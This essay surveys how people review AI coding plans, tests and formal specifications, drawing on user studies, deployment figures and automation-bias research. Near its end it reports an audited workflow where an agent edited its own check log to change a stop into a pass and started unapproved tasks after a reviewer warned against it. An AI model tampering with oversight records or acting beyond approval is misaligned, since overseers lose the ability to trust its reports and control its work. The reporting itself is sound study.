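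In the tests, revising the whole plan left at least 97% of the other nodes unchanged on average, for every kind of repair. Some participants had expected the opposite. One compared whole-plan revision to "rolling a dice" and avoided it for fear of losing good work. However, a reviewer's own feedback would probably be less exact than the test instructions, and the model would have to guess more.

### Which errors a plan exposes

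Plans work best for catching a wrong interpretation, such as one average for the whole shop instead of one per customer, because readers can compare a sentence with what they meant. They can spot a step that nobody requested, such as the content safety check, in the same way.

Missing steps are harder to notice because there is nothing in the plan to object to. NeuroSync's tree of goals could help, since a goal with no linked subtask would stand out. But the tool builds the tree from the user's prompts, so if the manager never mentions cancelled orders, both the goals and the subtasks will probably omit them.

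A graph makes the order of steps explicit. If the node "Remove cancelled orders" comes after "Calculate each buyer's average", the arrows show that the averages will include cancelled orders. Other connection errors require closer reading. He and colleagues found that when models produced faulty plans without deliberate sabotage, most of the faults were bad links or mismatched inputs and outputs, and the overall logic was usually sound. Such a plan looks sensible to someone who reads only the node descriptions.

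Plans often leave out edge cases in the data. In one of Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tasks, participants had to find the most common tag for each theme in a list of anime series. The step "Group by theme and count the tags" is sound, but the data was capitalized inconsistently, so code that matches text exactly would count one tag as several. Showing the data next to the plan can help. In another task, a participant opened a column's summary statistics, saw "Unknown" among the genres and changed the assumptions to deal with it. The shop's manager could check a list of order statuses and see that the database uses the spelling "canceled" before the model writes a filter with the wrong spelling.

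Unexpected library behaviour and coding slips are harder to catch by reviewing a plan, because they arise when the model writes the code, after the plan is finished. One participant in the data analysis study found an unwanted operation only by asking about `fillna()`, a function in the generated code that was replacing missing values with "Unknown". The join that drops the shop's guest buyers is an error of this kind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroSync deals mainly with task-level errors and leaves bugs in the code to the user.

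The earlier finding that readers could recognise about 82% of bugs came from detailed translations of finished programs. A plan written in advance has less detail and can't include choices the model hasn't made yet, so it probably reveals a smaller share of errors. That share may also fall as models improve, if errors in plans become rarer faster than errors in code. In a study by He and colleagues, three models wrote 200 plans each, and 51 of the plans from GPT-3.5 Turbo were faulty, compared with 28 from GPT-4o-mini and 5 from GPT-5-mini.

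### How much detail to include

Adding detail brings more decisions into view, but it also makes the plan longer. The last step of the shop's plan could appear in any of these forms:

- Look up each buyer's name in the accounts table.
- Look up each buyer's name in the accounts table. Keep buyers who have no account, and show their email address instead.
- Match orders to accounts by email address, ignoring capital letters and spaces at either end. Keep every order, including those with no match. Where there is no name, show the email address.

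The shortest version conceals the decision about guest buyers. The next one settles it in terms that any manager can judge. The longest also covers differences in how people type their addresses, but it takes about as much reading as the code:

```sql
SELECT COALESCE(accounts.name, orders.email)
FROM orders LEFT JOIN accounts
  ON LOWER(TRIM(orders.email)) = LOWER(TRIM(accounts.email))
```

Reading a whole plan at this level would save a programmer little time compared with reading the program. It would help someone who can't read SQL, but only if they were willing to read all of it.

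Participants in the user studies complained about both too little and too much detail. Some of Kazemitabaar and colleagues' participants found that Phasewise's plan didn't explain how the model would calculate something, so they generated the code to find out. But participants felt significantly more overwhelmed by the information in Phasewise than by the chat baseline. Some NeuroSync users wanted short, abstract nodes, while others asked for variable names. YM and colleagues deliberately made their statement formal and complete, and participants said they only glanced at it because it was long and formal. One expert doubted that it would be possible to review all the rules of a complicated chatbot.

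*CoLadder* (Yen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lets programmers choose how detailed a plan should be. They break a goal such as "create a login page" into a tree of smaller prompts, each linked to its own segment of code, and can expand difficult branches while keeping routine ones short. But programmers have no reason to expand a prompt they think is clear, even if it is ambiguous. For example, a programmer might write "validate email when form submitted" and expect a check as soon as the user clicks the button, while the generated code runs the check only when the program calls an API. Yen and colleagues also repeat an earlier warning that very detailed prompts can turn English into a "highly inefficient programming language".

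NeuroSync reduces how much users have to read by merging nodes unrelated to their latest change. All 12 participants liked this, but a merged node can hide an error that was there from the start. Stepwise spreads the detail over several smaller reviews. Its users found each piece easier to check, but some disliked not knowing what would come next, and they had to commit to early decisions without seeing their consequences.

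In a narrow field, a specialist can decide in advance how detailed a plan must be. Microsoft's project page for *PwR* describes a later tool, PwR Studio, in which a developer who knows the field defines a small language for the representation, with built-in safeguards. A language for sales reports could require every plan to specify the order statuses, the time zone and how to treat guest buyers. The manager would then have three short answers to review.

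## Tests and formal conditions as the thing reviewed

The shop's manager could also settle these three points by judging examples. She would see one customer's orders, including a cancelled one, next to a proposed average, and decide whether that average is right, instead of approving the words "leave out cancelled orders". Such an example is a test, which pairs an input with the output the program should produce. A formal condition is a more general statement, precise enough for a computer to check, that must hold before or after a function runs.

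### What an example settles

A sentence in a plan covers every case, so the reader has to think of the individual cases. A manager who overlooks the phrase "whatever its status" may still object to an example that shows an average of $100 for someone who paid for two orders of $40 and $60. Examples can also cover points that a plan leaves out. The manager can decide, without knowing how databases store times, whether an order placed at 9 p.m. on 31 October belongs in the October report.

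An approved test also constrains the code more tightly than prose does, because the tool can run it. A program that gives the wrong output fails, however the model interpreted the request. Showing the model the test without running it constrains the code less. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) included all of HumanEval's own tests in their prompts to GPT-4-32k, an OpenAI model from 2023, and only 70.4% of its programs passed them.

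Models may now follow such examples more reliably. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gave two models approved examples, and all 210 programs they generated behaved as required on the approved input. But a prose rule worked just as well if it stated exactly which cases it covered. A test's main advantage is that the tool can check the result afterwards. This check covers only the tested inputs, though people may treat a pass as proof that the whole program is correct.

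### How TiCoder chooses a question

People have time to judge only a few examples, so the choice of examples matters. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which looks for tests on which the model's own programs disagree. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a function. A model generates many candidate programs and, separately, many tests.
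2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and shows it to the user.
4. The user says whether the test should pass or fail, or that the function needn't handle this input. In another version, the user can supply the correct output.
5. The tool discards every candidate that conflicts with the answer. If the function needn't handle the input, it discards nothing.
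6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. It then returns the approved tests and the surviving programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

To measure how evenly a test divides the candidates, TiCoder calculates

s(t) = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

where p is the number of candidates that pass test t and f is the number that fail it. Candidates that crash don't count. An even split scores 1, and either answer then removes half of the candidates. A test on which all candidates agree scores 0.

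Suppose a model writes eight programs for the shop. They differ in whether they count cancelled orders, whether they use New York time or UTC, and whether they include guest buyers, and each of the eight combinations occurs once. Three questions are enough to find the right one:

| Example shown to the manager | Programs left after "should pass" |
|---|---|
| A registered customer places orders of $40, $60 and $200 in mid-October and cancels the last. The report gives an average of $50. | 4 |
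| A registered customer places one order, for $80, at 9 p.m. in New York on 31 October. The October report gives an average of $80. | 2 |
| A guest places one order, for $30, in mid-October. The report gives an average of $30. | 1 |

The manager has now dealt with all three errors, including the join, which the original plan could not show.

Now suppose she gets the second question wrong. She sees the stored time, 1 a.m. on 1 November, and answers that the test should fail. The tool discards the two remaining programs that use New York time, including the correct one. She answers the third question correctly and receives a program that handles cancelled orders and guests properly but uses UTC. No later question can reveal the mistake, because all the remaining programs use UTC. Like a harmful edit, a wrong answer removes a correct program that the model had already written.

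If a reviewer has a 90% chance of answering each of three questions correctly, and her errors are independent, the chance that the correct program survives all three is 0.9³, or about 73%.

### The study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task had a fixed set of five programs, one correct and four faulty ones generated by GPT-3.5, and participants had to say which program, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five programs. The second asked whether two tests should pass or fail, and the third asked for the correct outputs for the inputs in those tests. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers.

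Average correctness was 0.40 with no questions, 0.84 with pass-or-fail questions and 0.64 when participants supplied the outputs. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Participants reported a lower mental load with both kinds of question (28.0 and 29.5 out of 100, against 45.5 without questions), and the questions didn't make the tasks take longer overall.

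The design favoured TiCoder in some ways. The researchers had picked tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs, and a correct program was always available. The study therefore shows that good questions help people choose among five programs, but not how often the tool finds good questions or how the result compares with accepting a single directly generated program.

Participants found it harder to supply a test's output than to judge a proposed one. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply their own said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. In another task, however, everyone given pass-or-fail questions rejected a test whose proposed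 output was wrong.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared asking people to supply a program's outputs with asking them multiple-choice questions about its general behaviour. For example, if a table has several rows for one user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record? Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but gave the correct output only 64.1% of the time. The gap was small for tables (93.8% against 86.7%) and large for image searches (92.3% against 57.8%), where participants had to inspect each picture and often missed objects. An example is easy to judge when the input is small and the answer is already on the screen, but a general question can be easier when people have to work out the answer themselves.

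### The benchmark with a simulated user

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran an evaluation without people, using the reference solutions to answer the questions. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks, and generated 100 programs and 50 tests per task. On MBPP, GPT-4-32k's success rate rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one pass-or-fail question and 83.7% after five. The rate for the older code-davinci-002 rose from 48.3% to 82.0% after five.

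These models are now obsolete, so the figures are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. Even for the models tested, the gains are an upper bound, because the simulated user never made a mistake. TiCoder also selects among programs without repairing them. For about 13% of the MBPP tasks, none of GPT-4-32k's 100 programs was correct, so no answer from the user could have led to a correct one.

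### When the candidates agree on the wrong answer

If all eight of the shop's programs used UTC, every test of the time zone would score 0, and TiCoder would have no basis for asking about it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that this kind of agreement is common. It tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on versions of the MBPP tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, and sampled ten programs for each task. For 23% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved the same way and were wrong.

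They also simulated a dialogue based on ClarifyGPT, an earlier tool that turns disagreements between programs into plain-language questions. A model with access to the intended solution played the user, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs. On the ambiguous tasks, the dialogue raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, but 23% of the tasks ended with a wrong program before the tool had asked anything. By the end of the dialogue, programs that agreed were wrong almost as often as they were right. Richter and Papadakis didn't test TiCoder, but it has the same weakness because it also relies on disagreement between programs.

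Ordinary generated tests often miss the ambiguity too. Mitsui deliberately left one decision open in each of 40 tasks and had three models write test suites. In 42.7% of the 600 suites, no test could distinguish between the two readings of the task.

Mitsui creates the disagreement deliberately. A model lists the open points in a request and, for each one, writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point. For the shop, one program would use UTC and the other New York time. The tool keeps an example only if the two programs give different outputs for it, and the person chooses the output they want. This produced an example that isolated the planted decision in 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with another.

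No people took part, so it isn't known how well they would answer the questions, and they might face many of them. When Mitsui asked models to review the requirements of ten of the tasks, three times each, the models found the planted decision every time but listed a median of seven points per review.

### Conditions that cover every input

The program can still go wrong on an untested input, no matter how many examples the manager approves. Even when Barnaby and colleagues gave two earlier example-based tools only correct answers, the tools returned the wrong program for nearly a quarter of the tasks that involved tables or JSON, a text format for structured data. Most of these programs were right on every input in the tool's collection but wrong on others.

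Formal conditions are meant to close this gap. A precondition states what must be true before a function runs, for example that no order has a negative value. A postcondition states what must be true of the result. A model drafts these conditions from the request and the function's name and inputs, translating its interpretation of the user's intent into code or logic. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. A postcondition for the second reading would require the result to contain exactly the numbers that occur once in the input.

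A checker can evaluate the condition each time the program runs and report an error if it is false. A program verifier can instead try to prove, before the program runs, that every input allowed by the precondition leads to a result that satisfies the postcondition. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, works this way.

A proof shows that the code satisfies the approved condition, but the condition may not match what the user meant. Lahiri points out that only the user can judge whether it does.

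### Conditions that are too weak

For the shop's report, a model might draft this postcondition:

*For every row in the report, the average equals the total value of that buyer's uncancelled October orders divided by the number of those orders.*

The correct report satisfies this condition, but so does a report without any guest buyers, because the condition applies only to rows that exist. Even an empty report satisfies it, so a verifier could accept the program with the faulty join. The condition should also require a row for every buyer with an uncancelled October order.

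Even expert reviewers can miss that a condition accepts wrong results. Lahiri describes a condition for finding the elements common to two lists, which experts had labelled "strong". It required the result to contain no repeats and only elements that appear in both lists, so an empty result always satisfied it. An automated check found the problem. In Lahiri's terms, the condition is sound, because it doesn't reject correct results, but incomplete, because it accepts some wrong ones.

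Recent models still write weak conditions. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify that two numbers have no common factor greater than 1. Its condition required only that they not both be even, which wrongly allows 3 and 6. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that in 115 failures by models writing Dafny code and specifications, 60 specifications were too weak and only four were trivial. Weak conditions are harder to spot than trivial ones because they look like real requirements.

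Preconditions that no input can satisfy are a related problem, because any code then meets the specification. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a tool that detects this by adding a postcondition that is always false, which should make the proof fail. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof is not evidence that the code is correct.

A "verified" program can therefore have been checked for very little. For *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier code generation system with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of its outputs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues treat these failures as a sign that the specifications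 missed part of the requirement, though other causes are possible.

Models can write much better formal conditions when tests guide them. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that model-written conditions were logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of 110 programs. Tests exposed some weak or overly strict drafts that the verifier had accepted. Some were negative tests, which pair an input with a wrong output that the condition should reject.

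### Whether people can judge a condition

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions with postconditions that older OpenAI models had written. Participants recognised 74% of the correct conditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

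Of the people who saw one incorrect condition, 90% thought it was correct. The function it described returns each element common to two lists only once, but the condition kept repeats from the first list, so it would reject a correct result whenever that list repeated a shared element.

"Incorrect" in this study means that a condition rejects a valid output, so the 49% doesn't measure how often people notice that a condition is too weak. Participants separately rated how completely each condition captured the function's behaviour. For the correct conditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs each condition could detect. Participants could also see the finished function and were told to assume it was correct, a reference that someone reviewing a condition before any code exists doesn't have.

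Explanations in English didn't help overall. Comments that left out part of a condition led to lower accuracy than exact comments, but to more confidence than no comment. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) had found something similar in *STL*, with a logic for describing robot behaviour over time. They asked 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, whether a specification guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. Only 45% of the answers were correct, and participants tended to approve. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

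A tool could instead show people a wrong result that the condition accepts. The shop's manager may not notice that "for every row" leaves out the guests, but she can say whether a report is acceptable if it omits a guest who spent $30. In a think-aloud study by Kaufman and Murali, ten programmers worked through a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a condition wrong, though usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. A tool could supply the counterexample before the person suspects anything, but it would first have to generate a report with a missing guest.

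## Plan and specification review in working software teams

Several widely used coding agents now include plan review, and some teams extend it to a series of documents for each change. Evidence of how people use it at work comes from usage logs, interviews and stored files. These sources show what people approve and how closely they say they read, but seldom whether an approved plan was right, because real projects have no known correct plan to compare it with.

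### What an approval sets in motion

Claude Code starts with a plan only if someone selects plan mode. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode is also the first option on the plan approval prompt. A user who picks it may not have to decide anything else until the code is finished, because auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The second model blocks actions that go beyond the request, reach unrecognised infrastructure or seem to follow hostile text that the agent has read, so these checks would not stop a database query that counts cancelled orders.

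Approval takes very little effort. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but it approves the plan when the approval prompt is open, so a user could approve a plan by accident.

Cursor suggests its Plan Mode when the user types words that indicate a complex task. It saves plans in the user's home directory, where colleagues won't see them unless the user moves them to the project's folder. Amazon's coding tool Kiro has a comparable feature. As described in Kiro's *Plan agent*, a read-only agent gathers requirements, does research, breaks the work into tasks and hands the plan over for execution once the user approves it.

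Some experienced users avoid such features. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a programmer recalls never really using plan mode because an early version annoyingly kept asking for permissions during planning.

### Requirements, design and task files

Spec-driven development spreads the review over several files. Typically, the agent drafts a requirements file, then a design based on the requirements, then a task list based on the design. For the shop's report, the requirements might exclude cancelled orders, the design might describe how to join orders to accounts, and the tasks might be to write the query and then a test for it.

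Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, compared the documentation of the main tools and measured the specifications that people had written with them in popular public projects. Four of the tools are Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit, Fission AI's OpenSpec, and Conductor, which works with the coding agent Gemini CLI:

| Tool | Where a person approves | How the tool checks code against the specification | Median length of a specification |
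|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Between phases | Optional tests derived from the requirements | 877 words |
| Spec Kit | The user starts each step | On request, for each change | 1,286 words |
| OpenSpec | No approval required | On request, for each change | 334 words (changes in progress) |
| Conductor | After the specification, the plan and each phase | Tests written first, and a manual check in each phase | 290 words |

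A chain of planning files gives people more chances to catch an error than a single plan does. A join that drops guest buyers, for example, would not appear in the requirements but might appear in the design. But an omission can pass through the whole chain. If the time zone is missing from the requirements, it will probably be missing from the later files too, and each file will be consistent with the one before.

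### HULA at Atlassian

The most detailed usage figures come from Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a tool that Atlassian added to its own engineers' copy of Jira. The engineer picks an issue, which is a written description of a bug or feature, and a GPT-4 agent proposes which files to change and how to change each one. The engineer can edit the file list and the proposed changes, ask for a new plan, or approve the plan. A second agent then writes the code and revises it until the code passes automatic checks or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The engineer reviews the code and can open a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change and merge it into the shared code.

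HULA was available to 260 people in July 2024 and 2,600 by mid-September. In two months they used it on 663 issues:

| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage | Share of all issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer requested a plan | 663 | – | 100% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
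| Colleagues merged it | 56 | 59% | 8% |

The largest drop came after engineers saw the code, when they opened no pull request for 281 of the 376 issues with code. Not all 281 were failures, because HULA also let engineers copy the code to a separate branch and work on it there. In a survey, the most common complaints were that the code did the wrong thing (25 of 88 responses) and that changes were incomplete (17). Another 14 respondents found it hard to return to an earlier stage, which matters when someone discovers a mistake in the plan only after reading the code.

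Atlassian kept the tool, and *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged pull requests. Atlassian's engineers had submitted more than 950,000 pull requests in 2024. The success rates are out of date because GPT-4 is far behind current models, but interpreting an approval rate poses the same problem with any model.

### Why a high approval rate does not show that errors were caught

An approval rate is the share of plans that people approve, whatever their reasons. Suppose a model writes 100 plans and 30 of them are wrong. A team that corrects all 30 and then approves every plan has an approval rate of 100%, and so does a team that approves every plan without reading it. A third team could match HULA's 82% by discarding 18 sound plans and approving the rest, including all 30 wrong ones.

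Takerngsaksiri and colleagues don't report how many plans engineers edited before approving them, or how many were wrong. They also counted every engineer who stopped at a stage as dropping out, so the 94 plans without approval include any that people abandoned for unrelated reasons.

Other results from the same project suggest that some approved plans were poor. The researchers ran HULA without human help on 369 finished issues from Atlassian's own projects. The planner's list of files exactly matched the files engineers had changed for only 15% of the issues. In the deployment, engineers chose which issues to try and could add detail to the description, which should have improved the plans. Still, only 41% of the 109 survey respondents agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the issue. The survey went only to people who had used HULA to generate code, so every respondent had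 approved at least one plan. Some of the other 59% gave a neutral answer, and respondents rated their experience in general, not a particular plan.

To find out whether review caught errors, Atlassian would have needed an independent judgement of each plan before and after the engineer's edits. Judging the code instead is also difficult. A follow-up paper, *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents* (2025), reports that running unit tests took a lot of computation and that scores from a language model varied.

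A merged pull request is weak evidence that anyone checked the code carefully. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from coding agents. In 79.1% of them, the record showed no exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer. Some reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to change, but the record would look the same if they hadn't read it.

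### How closely people read specifications

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a tool for spec-driven development, and analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories, and studied in detail 266 popular repositories with a sustained history of work on specifications.

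Seven of the 21 interviewees read specifications in full. Another seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left the review mainly to other AI agents. Those who read them in full typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed a specification together.

Interviewees who approved more often didn't necessarily read more. Seven approved each phase of every change, but only three of them read specifications in full. Another ten approved the specification and then let agents implement it with little supervision. The specification was this group's main point of human control, but only three of the ten read it in full. These counts come from matching the participant lists that Agarwal and colleagues published. The groups are small, and because the interviewees were volunteers with a strong interest in the method, other developers may well read less.

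The public repositories contain little evidence that a second person read the specifications. Nearly all specification files (98.3%) had a single author. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to lines of a specification, and people started only 112 discussions across all 266 repositories. A colleague may still have read a file without commenting or discussed it elsewhere.

Delegating the reading to an agent is risky because, if one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can affect all three. The shop's agent could specify, implement and test the report in UTC, and every check would pass. A second agent might notice the problem, but it would have no more information than the first about what the manager wants.

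### The plan as a stand-in for the work

Developers may read a plan carefully so that they can read less code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The interviews covered what developers do before, during and after an agent's run, and the researchers grouped the answers into four forms of oversight.

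Developers can control the agent in advance, for example by writing standing instructions for a project or listing files the agent must never delete. In co-planning, they draft and revise a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves. Participants rarely watched the agent work in real time, perhaps because they gave it small, quick tasks. Of these forms of oversight, they discussed review after the run most.

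The main difficulty in co-planning was deciding how specific to be. One developer described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent wrote code that stopped at T, but the developer expected a new setting for how long to stop, which had seemed too obvious to mention in the plan. Others overexplained, for example by telling the agent to use Python in a project where that seemed obvious. Developers often couldn't tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved.

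When they reviewed the finished work, participants relied on four shortcuts:

1. They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the code.
2. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
3. They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for anything that looked wrong.
4. They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them, such as an unfamiliar library or programming language.

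The first shortcut causes the most trouble for plan review. Teams that take it assume that the code always follows the plan, which sets the last factor in the catch rate to 1, and they skip reading the code, which might have revealed a departure. They also leave errors that arise only during coding, such as the shop's faulty join, unexamined.

One participant took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. The study relies on participants' accounts of their own habits, so it can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through. Participants used mid-2025 agents on small tasks, and longer runs would make it even harder to read everything.

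### What the gates caught in one audited workflow

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined records from a Claude Code workflow with six stages: a decision record, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. The user must approve each document before the next stage begins. Claude Opus 5 did nearly all the work. The two researchers ran all nine pieces of work in the sample, across seven projects, in September and October 2026. Five of the nine produced books, research papers or similar documents instead of software.

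The study's counts come from two automatic checks and exclude the errors that the researchers found when they approved documents. In the first check, a separate AI reviewer compared each document with a fixed list of defects. Reports survive for 20 documents from four projects. The first review of 15 of these, including all four specifications and all four task lists, found at least one defect serious enough to block progress. The most common defects were technical claims without evidence, subjective criteria for success, and tests that nobody could run as written.

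No person verified that these were real defects. The reviewer's instructions described a clean report as the usual result, but only five of 111 reviews produced one. The reviewer may have been finding real problems in poor documents, or objecting too readily. The study also had no set of known defects against which to measure how many the reviewer missed.

The second check compared the project's files before and after each block of tasks to find changes that no task had declared. It flagged 11 of 247 comparisons. Cloud-storage software altering files in the background caused six of the flags, and the agent that carried out the tasks caused only one. The rules required work to stop after every flag, but it stopped after only four. The main agent ran this check and recorded the results itself. It once logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass, but the script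 edited the wrong row and left the original entry unchanged.

Approval also failed outright in one case, during the revision of a technical book. The agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The researchers gave an ambiguous answer, which the agent took as permission to add four tasks to a list they had already approved. The AI reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the agent edited them and began the work within two minutes, without asking. The researchers later objected and ordered it to restore the figures.

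In this workflow, nearly every rule was an instruction the model was supposed to follow, including the rule to wait for approval. In Claude Code's own plan mode, the software normally blocks edits, so the agent can't start early by misreading an answer.

The researchers designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed the logs under their direction. The researchers didn't compare the workflow with one that had no gates, so the results don't show what the gates prevented.

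### Specifications that go out of date

A team can discard a plan for a single change when the work is done, but a specification it keeps must stay accurate. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a specification can stop matching the code. The agent can depart from the specification, for example by making a login session expire after 60 minutes when the specification says 30. The specification can also decay, as it would if the team later decided on 60 minutes and changed only the code. Eight interviewees described departures by agents, and seven described decay.

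An outdated specification can mislead later reviewers. Suppose the shop opens a branch in London, and a developer hurriedly changes the report to use each branch's local time. The specification still requires New York time. Months later, an agent reads it and plans to change the report back. A reviewer who compares the plan with the specification will see that they match and approve a harmful change. Practitioners often skip specifications for small fixes and emergencies, so such gaps can arise easily.

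In the detailed sample, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, or saved revision. This doesn't show that most were outdated, because many were records of finished changes that nobody was supposed to update, and moving a file can drop its earlier commits from the count. OpenSpec keeps separate files that describe the current system, and 47% of those had a single commit. To identify outdated specifications, researchers would have to check whether the code had changed while its specification stayed the same.

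Teams mostly compare specifications with code when they finish a change. The built-in checks in OpenSpec and Spec Kit cover one change at a time and run only on request. Agarwal and colleagues didn't establish whether any tool keeps checking afterwards. Some interviewees had built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent, but these were costly and sometimes unreliable. One reported that a verification command worked about half the time. Even a reliable check shows only that the specification and the code disagree, and a person still has to decide which is right.

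Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes agents checking pull requests against the original plan before a human reviewer sees them. This check could catch an agent's departures from the plan, but not errors in the plan itself.

### How long a specification should be

Practitioners who favour detail say that agents can't infer everything from the code. One team in Agarwal and colleagues' interviews added implementation instructions where it expected the agent to perform badly. Another listed error codes and interface definitions so that the agent would connect two systems correctly. A language model classified 77.6% of 1,000 specifications from the sample as containing some implementation detail, even though OpenSpec and Spec Kit tell users to leave it out.

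Writing a specification can also help people work out what they want. Some interviewees read the agent's draft and found questions they hadn't yet decided. Another said that a product owner, the person who decides what a team should build, could now see what the developers were doing. Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. The benefit may come from thinking the task through beforehand, which a short plan would also encourage.

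Several tool users found long documents written by agents tiring to read, and one called human attention the bottleneck. A specification can even be longer than the code it describes. Implementation details can also go out of date. About three quarters of the specifications that included them named things such as functions, files or library versions, which can change while the program's behaviour stays the same. One team on Reddit found that spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't prove that the code was better. Even supporters often considered the overhead too high for small changes.

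Several practitioners therefore focused on acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished software must meet. For the shop, these would cover cancelled orders, the time zone and guests, and would stay valid if a developer rewrote the query. Of the 11 interviewees who set such criteria or defined or reviewed the tests themselves, two described checking the agent's work as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and those who found checking easier did not necessarily catch more errors.

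## Why reviewers approve wrong plans and damage right ones

People approve flawed plans even when they have read them, can change them and know the model makes mistakes. Researchers studied this automation bias in aviation long before language models could write code. In plan review, people can also make a plan worse by editing it.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system didn't report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence that it is wrong.

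In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with a simple flight simulator. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. During the session, 100 events required attention, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

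The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the correct readings were on the same screen, and only one student followed none of them.

The students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, but its announcements and instructions were each 94% reliable, so exaggerated faith in it doesn't explain this. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

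The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without. The new errors that came with the aid can't be seen from these totals alone.

The shop's manager could make both kinds of error with a single plan. If she approves a first step that takes every order "whatever its status", she follows a wrong instruction. If she never asks about the time zone because it isn't in the plan, she misses a problem. Her job is harder than the students' in one respect, because nothing on her screen shows the right answer. She has to supply it from her own knowledge of the business or look in the database.

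### How a good record lowers checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, a related problem in which people monitor an automated system too little. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with monitoring for their attention. A developer who glances at a plan between two other jobs is in much the same position.

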